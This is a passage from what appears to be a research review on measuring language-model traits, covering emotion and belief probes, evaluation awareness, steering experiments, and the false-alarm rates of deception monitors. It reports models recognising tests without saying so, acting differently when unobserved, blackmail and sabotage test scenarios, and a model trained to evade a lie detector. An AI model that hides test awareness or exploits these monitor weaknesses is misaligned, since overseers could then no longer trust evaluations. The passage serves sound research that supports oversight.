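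In some replies, the probes showed raised negative emotion but the judge's scores did not. When asked about metaphysical uncertainty, the model wrote that it felt something like resistance, like "trying to hold a shape my thinking doesn't naturally take". The judge gave this 1.2 out of 10, classing it as curiosity rather than distress, while the depression probe read two standard deviations above its average.

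Anthropic found these mismatches were concentrated in replies where the model describes an emotion without expressing it. This fits how the probes work. They come from stories about characters' emotions and, according to the system card, respond to emotions associated with any character in the text, not just the assistant. A calm description of distress could therefore produce a high reading. The word "distress" in "not distress exactly" is a less likely cause, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that negation brings the reading close to zero by the later layers.

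Alternatively, the model may represent a negative state that it was trained to express mildly. Anthropic did find internal features related to hidden struggle and fake smiles in some of the replies. But in the example it gives, the model was writing about "performing contentment", so the features may only have reflected that topic. The judge may also have missed negative emotion expressed in restrained language.

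Some mismatches would occur by chance. If the probe and judge scores each followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.45, the figure for depression, about ten of the 450 replies would have a probe reading at least two standard deviations above average. A reply exactly two standard deviations above average would still have about a one in six chance of a below-average score from the judge. A few striking examples are therefore weak evidence of concealment. It would help to have the model quote the same description as another person's words. If the probe reading stayed as high, it would not be specific to the assistant.

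Emotion readings also correlate inconsistently with a model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between 64 activities. Its preference for an activity correlated at 0.71 with the reading for "blissful" and at −0.74 with the reading for "hostile". In the system card, four other Claude models chose between 3,600 mostly everyday tasks. Their preferences correlated at 0.35 to 0.43 with arousal, or emotional intensity, but only at −0.14 to 0.22 with valence, or how positive the emotion is.

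The difference may arise because the 64 activities included deliberately unpleasant and harmful ones, such as helping to defraud elderly people, which would strengthen any relationship between valence and preference. The two studies also read the probes at different tokens. Anthropic suggests that valence mattered less in the larger set because many of the preferred tasks involved hard problems or people in difficult circumstances.

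### When probes for ethical theories conflict

A model's values raise a similar problem, since a probe might find a moral principle that has little influence on the model's decisions. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained one probe on scenarios about duties and rules (deontology) and another on scenarios about consequences (utilitarianism). They scored the conflict between the two as

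C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the two probes' outputs and c is a probe's confidence, 2|p − 0.5|. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the second output is 0.5, that probe is completely unsure and the conflict is zero.

For scenarios with high or low conflict, the researchers drew ten answers from each model and computed the entropy of its choices, which is zero when all ten agree and highest when they split evenly. Choices were less consistent when conflict was higher, with a correlation between conflict and entropy of 0.362 in Mistral-7B, 0.290 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.317 in Llama-3.3-70B. These figures probably overstate the relationship across all scenarios, because the sample included only the top and bottom quarters by conflict.

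Xu and colleagues caution that difficult scenarios could independently make the probes disagree and the model's answers vary, and they did not control for difficulty. This weakens the interpretation that two moral principles compete inside the model and make its choice unstable, as do their later checks. The probes' outputs changed a lot when the team reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, so the probes partly detect wording. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or B but did not improve its ethical accuracy. The conflict score might still help flag unreliable answers if it predicts them better than simpler measures of uncertainty.

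### What a trait claim is about

| The claim is about | Example | Evidence that counts most |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition to act | The model shares money when it could keep it | Repeated choices in varied situations |
| A style of text | The model writes warmly | Ratings by independent readers |
| An internal state | The model represents itself as distressed | Activations, with evidence of whose emotion they represent and what it affects |

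In psychology, too, the best measurement depends on the trait. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) summarizes Vazire's finding that observers judge visible traits such as extraversion more reliably, while self-reports better capture internal ones such as neuroticism. We can't assume that a probe has the same advantage for internal traits, because it isn't a self-report.

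A persona vector can suggest situations to test, but the model's choices in those situations show whether it has the disposition. If steering makes a model use the word "kind" more often but give away no more money, it has changed the model's style without making it more generous. The tests should also cover different ways of setting up the model, because *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that the same persona can be safe or dangerous depending on how the model was given it.

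Internal readings also depend on the persona. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction, found by Gilg and colleagues, that tracks how much a model likes a task. For the ordinary assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil persona, the reading for phishing was high. Even an accurate measurement of the assistant's preferences may therefore not predict what the same model would prefer in another role.

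Claims about states are the hardest to support. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude has representations of emotion concepts but not functional emotions. Fear in people narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and Goldenberg and Gross would want to see similar lasting changes in how a model processes information. They also point out that each human emotion has variable patterns in the brain, whereas Claude seems to have one consistent vector for each emotion. The second point is weaker because averaging over many stories produces a single vector however much the individual cases vary.

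Sofroniew and colleagues claim only that the representations influence behavior in ways that resemble the effects of emotions, and their steering results support this. They found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the activations, and the readings mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text. A separate classifier, trained partly on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings, identified the hidden emotion 76% of the time, compared with about 7% by guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

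The judge's score of 1.2 is therefore good evidence that Claude's reply about resistance did not sound distressed. The high probe reading would be evidence about the model's state if researchers had ruled out that it merely reflected the topic. To find out whether the model is disposed to resist anything, they would have to give it a chance to resist and record what it does.

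## Awareness of being tested: what the model says, what its activations suggest, and what it does

A test that gives a model a chance to resist shows how it would act elsewhere only if the model acts the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, puts this assumption in doubt for every behavioral test. A model may behave well in a test because it always does or because it expects to be graded, and the result is the same in both cases.

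This problem has already disrupted a safety assessment. In January 2026, Apollo Research, an outside tester, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Preliminary tests found no severe misbehavior, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

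Researchers have four main ways to study evaluation awareness:

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model afterwards | Whether it can recognize the test | The question may prompt a recognition that didn't occur earlier |
| Search its written reasoning | Whether it mentions the test unprompted | It misses awareness that the model doesn't put into words |
| Read its activations | Whether they contain signs of awareness | The signs may come from test-like text |
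| Steer its activations | Whether suppressing those signs changes behavior | The steering may change behavior in other ways |

Awareness is unverbalized when the model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

### More recognition, fewer remarks

The UK AI Security Institute found that asking and searching can give opposite trends. It tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research in a simulated workplace, and Anthropic's system card gives the results:

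| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 (early version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognizes a single test conversation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6's answers to direct questions suggest that it was more aware of tests than Opus 4.5, although it mentioned them less. Counting only the remarks would lead to the opposite conclusion.

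It is uncertain how much awareness of being tested increased. Recognition of single tests rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, but accuracy at picking the test from a pair of conversations rose only from 72% to 80%. Picking from a pair only requires the model to rank the two conversations, so its accuracy works like an AUROC. Judging a single conversation also depends on how test-like it must seem before the model calls it a test. If the models' impressions of how test-like a conversation is follow bell curves of equal width, the improvement on pairs would raise recognition of single tests only to about 22% at the same false positive rate. The rest of the rise would come from a greater readiness to call any conversation a test. The Institute's summary doesn't include how often the models mistook real conversations for tests, which would help settle the question.

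The rate of unprompted remarks also depends on the test. Apollo saw high levels of them in early versions of Opus 4.6, while the Institute counted them in only 2.3% of conversations.

### Turning activations into text

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a way to translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is

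fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Guessing the average activation every time gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Both copies first learn from summaries of ordinary text, which brings the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, and the score reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

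To measure test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the team generated descriptions of the model's activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript. Another model checked the descriptions for references to a test, and one reference was enough to count the transcript as showing awareness. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned a test, and below 1% in ordinary use of claude.ai.

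The 26% isn't an estimate of how often the model believed it was being tested. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, 26% of transcripts would contain at least one mention. Random errors alone can't explain why transcripts of ordinary use scored so much lower under the same rule, but differences in subject matter might. One description that counted as awareness contained the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format". The verbalizer began as a copy of Claude, so it probably knows the benchmark too, and it could infer the benchmark from an activation that represents only a certain kind of programming problem.

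Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think such inferences are less likely with a verbalizer than when researchers question the model afterwards, because the verbalizer receives one activation instead of the whole conversation.

### Could the descriptions be inventions?

The training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild activations, whether or not they are true, and some contain invented details. A description of a couplet about a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many descriptions against their source texts, claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. Claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rule of counting a transcript after one mention in 50 does not take that recurrence into account.

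Researchers can catch invented details in a description of a model's activations by rereading the text, but rereading can't show whether a claim about the model's belief is true. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This may reflect what the model represented, or it may be a plausible invention based on the contrived scene.

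The team therefore checked whether the measure changed when awareness should change:

- Real use scored lower than most tests. Only two of 50 internal coding transcripts counted as aware, but both were about designing tests, so the measure can respond to the topic.
- Steering towards awareness raised the measure in all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steering altered the activations that the verbalizer read. The verbalizer may simply have described the added direction.
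- Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within noise. The rewriting also removed test-like wording, so a detector of wording would have responded too.

The blackmail test allowed a more direct check, because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions flagged fewer transcripts than a text search did, and they didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens next to where the model wrote it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing tests or conditions but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

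A different experiment gives better evidence that descriptions can capture something the model uses. A system prompt showed Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions mentioned it. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when the team added a random vector instead. This supports the descriptions of the reward, but it doesn't validate the 26% figure for test awareness.

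### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also used a verbalizer on Claude Mythos Preview, according to the system card that contains the emotion probes. The team applied it to automated audits, in which an AI auditor places the model in simulated situations. They removed audits that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then generated a description of the model's activations just before each reply.

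They found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of the replies and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, mostly without mentioning it in the text. Of whole conversations, 28.7% contained unverbalized awareness somewhere. In internal coding work, only seven of about 2,700 replies showed it. Anthropic cautions that the false alarm rate could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes, which would resemble the audits more closely.

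In one audit, the model played an assistant at a credit union. A user wanted to add a beneficiary to an account and hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model offered crisis-line information, and its written reasoning treated the user as a person who might be in distress. The verbalizer described the assistant as "being systematically evaluated against a rubric".

A probe flagged the same conversation, which made Anthropic more confident in the result. The team had built the probe by contrasting prompts that mention a test with prompts that don't. Across all the audits, though, the probe correlated only weakly with the verbalizer. At least one of them must therefore be a poor measure of awareness in most cases, and we can't tell which from a few examples where they agree.

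### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

To find out which internal methods work, researchers need to know when a model has recognized a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create a record of this by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognizes a test, without discussing the test or the symbol in its reasoning.

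The team first trained Qwen on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose X100 models add § when they believe they are in an evaluation. Qwen learned to use the symbol, but it also wrote at length about whether to use it. The team therefore had another model edit out those passages, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. For this stage, they kept only benchmark prompts that had produced the symbol and real user prompts that had not.

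They then ran the model on 16 sets of prompts, with a system prompt that identified it as an X100. In some runs, the system prompt also stated whether this was an evaluation. These are the shares of replies that contained the symbol on five of the sets:

| Prompts | No further information | "Evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
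| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated office emails) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real user prompts) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The training also suppressed most written remarks about tests. The original model remarked that a question looked like a test item in 10.1% of the reasoning samples the team checked, compared with 3.4% for the trained model. Remarks that the user might be testing it fell from 8.8% to 0.3%.

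### Probes, lenses and oracles

Donnelly and colleagues then used three kinds of internal method to predict which replies would contain the symbol:

- Ten linear probes. Four came from contrasting statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six came from the original model's written remarks about tests.
- The Jacobian lens, in 22 versions. Like the logit lens, it converts activations into token scores, but it first approximates the average effect of the remaining layers with a table of slopes. Each version measured how strongly an activation promoted certain words, in some cases comparing words like "benchmark" with words like "customer".
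- Activation oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The team asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, using 18 combinations of wording, scoring and layer.

The team built all three on the original model, so none of them could learn what the symbol meant. They tested each method at 11 positions in the text, on four sets of prompts where the model sometimes used the symbol and sometimes didn't. Apart from one artifact described below, the best position was just before the model began its reasoning. These are the AUROCs there for the best version of each method:

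| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The BBH column deserves little weight because its prompts all begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

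Even the higher medians overstate how well the methods work, because the team picked the best version of each method after seeing the results. At this position, the 95th percentile of 12 neutral directions was 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661. The original model, without oracle training, reached 0.580 when the team chose its best version the same way, so the oracle training added little.

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably detects the symbol. The probe and the lens worked fairly well on real user prompts, but an auditor without such a symbol to check against wouldn't know whether to trust them on a new set of prompts.

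### Is the marker a fair ground truth?

A low AUROC may mean that a method fails to detect awareness, or that the symbol doesn't track awareness. The evidence that the symbol tracks awareness is strongest for exam-like questions. When the original model's output included a remark that the prompt looked like a test question, the trained model used the symbol 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% for other prompts. The pattern reversed when the original model's output included a suspicion that the user was testing it: the trained model used the symbol 10.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% for other prompts.

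In the office emails, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of replies even when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation. The model had presumably processed that statement, so a missing symbol isn't good evidence that the model is unaware. If the model also omits the symbol while aware of being tested on other prompts, even a perfect detector of awareness would score badly when graded against the symbol.

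The statement "You are not currently being evaluated" nearly eliminated the symbol everywhere. Donnelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the symbol tracks evaluation status and not just question formats. But the statement doesn't make an exam question look any less like one. The model might have changed its belief about the situation, or it might have followed the stated status while still recognizing the benchmark.

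These doubts matter most for EvalAwareBench and Triggers, where the best probe performed close to chance. Both consist largely of harmful requests, and the original model's suspicions about those requests were mostly about the user's intentions. The symbol tracks that kind of awareness poorly, so the low scores may be due to a bad label as much as to bad probes.

The training may also have changed how the model represents tests, so that methods built on the original model no longer work. That would be a failure to transfer, and it wouldn't show that the activations lack the information. Auditors would face the same difficulty with a model that had learned to hide its awareness. A probe trained on the symbol and tested on new kinds of prompts could help separate these explanations.

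### Probes that detect the context but don't predict the response

Telling tests from real use is easier than predicting what a model will do in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the two tasks in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At its best layer, a probe built from 16 pairs of contrasting statements distinguished an honesty benchmark from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

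Within the benchmark, they then compared the probe's score on each prompt with a judge's rating of how clearly the reply showed awareness. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model, partly because the models rarely mentioned a test. In Qwen3-32B, only about 5% of replies were rated above zero, so even a probe that perfectly identified those replies would have a rank correlation of about 0.39. The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the highest correlation from a random direction exceeded the probe's.

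Yet steering along the probe's direction increased awareness in the replies by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. Donnelly and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a direction built from the same 16 pairs. Just before the reasoning began, it predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, but it was the most effective for steering of the directions they tried. Pushing towards evaluation raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. General disruption can't easily explain these opposite effects.

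### Does awareness change conduct?

According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, previous studies disagree about how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering test awareness changed safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

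Anthropic's steering experiments on Opus 4.6 also gave mixed results. Researchers suppressed four directions related to tests or fiction. Only one, which contrasted a simulated test with an ordinary conversation, produced a moderate increase in misconduct during automated audits. The increase was mainly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misconduct stayed near zero even when the model mentioned tests much less often.

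That last result is less reassuring than it seems, because a tool that turns activations into text still detected fairly high rates of unverbalized awareness of being tested in the blackmail test after the steering. If the tool's readings are right, we can't infer from the experiment how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test at all.

Anthropic suppressed three activation directions in an early version of Mythos Preview, for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when unobserved. Misconduct increased moderately, again mostly through cooperation with misuse, but remained below that of unsteered Opus 4.6. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The situations that evoked the most unverbalized awareness also showed no obvious difference in alignment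 scores.

Anthropic suggests two explanations for Opus 4.6's increased cooperation with misuse. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real deployment than in tests. Or assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would apply the same caution in real use.

The steering may also have weakened refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of a model's reasoning. The rate at which models mentioned a test ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values for the other sentences cut the rate to at most 1.4%.

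In QwQ-32B, the same intervention also made the model refuse less, even in replies where it hadn't mentioned a test. The loss of written remarks about being tested explained only 4 to 10% of the drop in refusals. When Feng and colleagues preserved the part of the neurons' output that lay along a refusal direction, about half of the drop disappeared while the remarks stayed suppressed. So about half of the apparent effect of awareness came from changing refusal directly. The other half could come from awareness, or from other effects on refusal that a single direction doesn't capture.

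The same overlap could explain much of Anthropic's result, since a model with weaker refusals would cooperate more with misuse. Anthropic's random directions control for general disruption but not for this overlap, because they have no particular connection to refusal. A more informative control would remove the refusal component from each awareness direction and repeat the steering. If cooperation with misuse still rose, that would be better evidence that the model behaves more safely because it suspects a test.

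## Which measurement to trust for which question

When a model behaves well in a test but its activations suggest that it recognized the test, the decision whether to release it depends on which measurement gets more weight. Researchers disagree about that.

### Three views on priority

One view is that behavior should decide, because a model harms people through what it writes and does. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds a practical argument. Suppose a deception probe gives suspicious readings whenever researchers offer a model a fake chance to escape, but the model never does anything wrong. The essay predicts that this won't persuade a company to take strong action, however well supported the method is, because people will want evidence of misconduct they can understand. This argument is about what persuades people, so the probe's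 readings could still be accurate.

The main objection is that a model may recognize the test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls two models θ and θ′ equivalent under a test if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of results D that the test can produce

A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it notices signs of a test can both pass, so we can't tell from a pass which one we have. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. To show that ordinary fine-tuning can produce the second kind of model, Santos-Grueiro trained a version of Llama-3.2-3B that complied whenever the prompt openly signaled an evaluation, but not reliably when the prompt only implied one. A failed test is still informative, because it shows that the model can misbehave.

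Others give priority to internal measurements because training acts directly on outputs. Berger points out that deception succeeds only when nobody notices it, so a developer who rewards honest-looking replies also rewards undetected deception. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, adds that monitors without access to a model's activations can't detect knowledge that the model doesn't express.

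Training can change activations too. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to read knowledge that a model withholds, but it also describes a model trained to evade that method. Internal measurements also depend partly on behavior. To test whether a probe detects lies, a researcher has to run it on replies already known to be lies, and that knowledge usually comes from what the model said or did elsewhere.

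Joshi and colleagues take a third position, that researchers should state the claim before choosing the evidence. They give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same. Only one is magnetized, and the difference appears only near a magnet. Similarly, a behavioral test and a probe can each miss differences that the other would reveal. The question "Is this model honest?" is too vague to show which one to use, but researchers who want to know how often the model will deny a known fault to a customer should use a behavioral test.

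Such precision can help engineers even when a method already works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind team's move from reverse-engineering models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress empirically. Joshi and colleagues see their approach as a complement to this kind of work, because a precise claim helps predict when a method's success will carry over to new conditions. Many lie detectors have worked on one dataset and failed on the next, which suggests that engineers need this help. The third position is the most convincing of the three, because the other two are each right about some claims and wrong about others.

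### Five purposes

| Purpose | What leads, and why | What checks it | What a mismatch should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting conduct in use | Behavior in realistic conditions, because it samples the conduct in question | Internal signs that the model recognized the test | Trust in the test, which needs to be more realistic |
| Estimating what a model could do | The best behavior after serious attempts to bring out the ability, because one real success proves it | Probes for knowledge missing from the answers | The score becomes a lower bound, and testers try harder |
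| Attributing a belief or intention | Answers and choices across many situations, because a belief should affect more than one reply | Activations, with a test of whether the model uses them | The claim, which shrinks to what the evidence supports |
| Monitoring live traffic | Monitors that read the text, because reviewers can check their alarms | Monitors that read activations | The reply goes to a reviewer |
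| Choosing a repair | Internal measurements, because different faults can cause the same behavior | Behavior after the repair | The diagnosis |

If a model behaves well on a test but has internal signs of knowing it was being tested, the result is weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Those signs don't show that the model would have behaved badly if it hadn't known.

When the question is what a model can do, a low test score and a high probe reading can both be accurate. For example, the model that answered YES to every logic question scored 50%, but four worked examples raised its accuracy to almost 82%. The mismatch matters more when developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous material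 about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who looked only at the lower test scores could release such a model without realizing that users might recover the knowledge.

Internal measurements are most useful for choosing a repair. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the reason using their method for turning activations into text descriptions. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply, so that word alone was not the cause. The descriptions helped the team find faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in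 the original language.

An instruction to answer in English might have hidden this fault without correcting the data. The descriptions helped the team decide where to look, but they didn't prove the cause by themselves. The faulty data was much stronger evidence. If the behavior had continued after the team corrected the data, they would have needed another explanation.

When the repair involves steering, a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which direction will work. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests looking instead at how strongly an internal feature connects to later parts of the model.

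### When most alarms are false

Monitoring differs from the other purposes because the behavior in question may be very rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If b is the share of replies that are deceptive, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, a million replies produce 950 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7% of the alarms are real.

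The next table gives counts per million replies when deception is more common, and when the probe catches only half as many cases because they differ from its training data.

| Deceptive replies | Hit rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Deceptive replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47.5% | 475 | 9,990 | 4.5% | 525 |
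| 1 in 20 | 95% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83.3% | 2,500 |
| 1 in 20 | 47.5% | 23,750 | 9,500 | 71.4% | 26,250 |

The same probe can therefore be reliable in an audit designed to provoke deception and wrong most of the time on ordinary traffic. The bottom two rows also show how a probe's failure to transfer can go unnoticed. A reviewer who checks only the alarms would see the share of real ones fall from 83% to 71%, which may not seem serious, while the probe is missing more than half of the deceptive replies. To find these misses, the reviewer also has to check some replies that raised no alarm.

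False alarms may also become more common on new data. Berger's probe with the fewest false alarms flagged about 5% of honest replies and caught 80% of deceptive ones. At those rates, if one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, only 1.6% of flagged replies would be deceptive.

Anthropic has published comparable figures for a monitor in use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's replies that asks it to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Although the model assesses itself, this is a behavioral measurement because it uses the model's written answer. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the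 monitor caught 78% of those, about 7% of its alarms would be real. The true hit rate could differ because the stronger classifier also makes mistakes.

A monitor like this can still be very useful if an alarm only triggers another check. In the original example, suppose a second monitor examines the 10,940 flagged replies, catching 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. About 855 real alarms and 500 false ones remain, so 63% of the remaining alarms are real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. A text monitor and an activation probe may be a better pair than two similar probes, though both could still react to the same misleading topic.

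### Why a silent probe is weak evidence of honesty

It's tempting to treat a reply that raises no alarm as honest. How much the silence tells us depends on the hit rate. It multiplies the odds that the reply is deceptive by

(1 − h) / (1 − f)

With the original probe, this factor is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. If one reply in 20 is deceptive, only one in 377 of the unflagged replies is. But if the hit rate has halved, the factor is 0.53, and one in 37 of the unflagged replies is deceptive. If the probe flags some kind of deception only as often as it flags honest replies, the factor is 1, and the absence of a flag is no evidence against that kind of deception.

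We often don't know a probe's hit rate on the deception we're worried about, because researchers measure hit rates on lies they requested, trained the model to tell, or recognized by other means. The rate may be lower for a model that misleads people with true statements or internally represents its falsehood as true. Even the corrected hit rate of 73% for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe came from deception its testers could identify.

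More negative readings from the probe don't necessarily help either. If the probe missed the first deceptive reply because it can't detect that kind of deception, it will probably miss the next hundred too. Multiplying the odds of deception by 0.05 for each reading would then produce high confidence from what is effectively one observation. And if developers train a model until the probe stops flagging deception, they may only have taught the model to evade the probe.

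### Does a probe read a belief?

To call a false statement a lie, we need to know that the model believed something else. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether two early methods could read such beliefs. For one method, they trained probes on the activations of a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, which they had not seen in training, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing.

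They then added the original facts to the training data, along with negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

Better training data may fix this particular failure. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that true statements in a training set tend to share other properties as well. They are also easy to verify online, for instance, or accepted by most Westerners. A probe for either property could score just as well as a probe for truth. They therefore propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

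| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly correct where the model should know the answer | The probe is at chance on well-known capitals |
| Coherence | Readings fit together when statements are negated, combined or reworded | The probe classifies a fact and its negation as true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | A probe trained on cities fails on arithmetic |
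| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | Changing the representation has no effect on the output |

To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher can take a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, find its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry", and push that activation towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation. This is a better test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because a direction that only promotes the word "False" could change that answer without affecting the recommendation.

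If a probe is accurate, coherent and uniform, but changing the representation it reads never affects the model's output, then by these standards that representation carries information about truth but barely qualifies as a belief. The probe could be reading something like the unused third entry in the toy model.

The intervention may have failed for another reason, for example because the researcher changed the wrong layer or only one of several copies. Herrmann and Levinstein also note that a model's output depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. An honest model and a deceptive one could both use the belief that a bridge is unsafe, one to warn people and the other to reassure them. A researcher who doesn't know the model's goal will find it hard to predict how changing the belief should affect the output.

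The other reply questions whether a belief has to be an internal representation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which say it does, with dispositionalist theories, which define belief by its connection to behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, which is roughly that people believe something if they are inclined to act in ways that would get them what they want if it and all their other beliefs were true. On this view, what a probe reads could indicate a belief without causing it, as a falling barometer indicates a storm.

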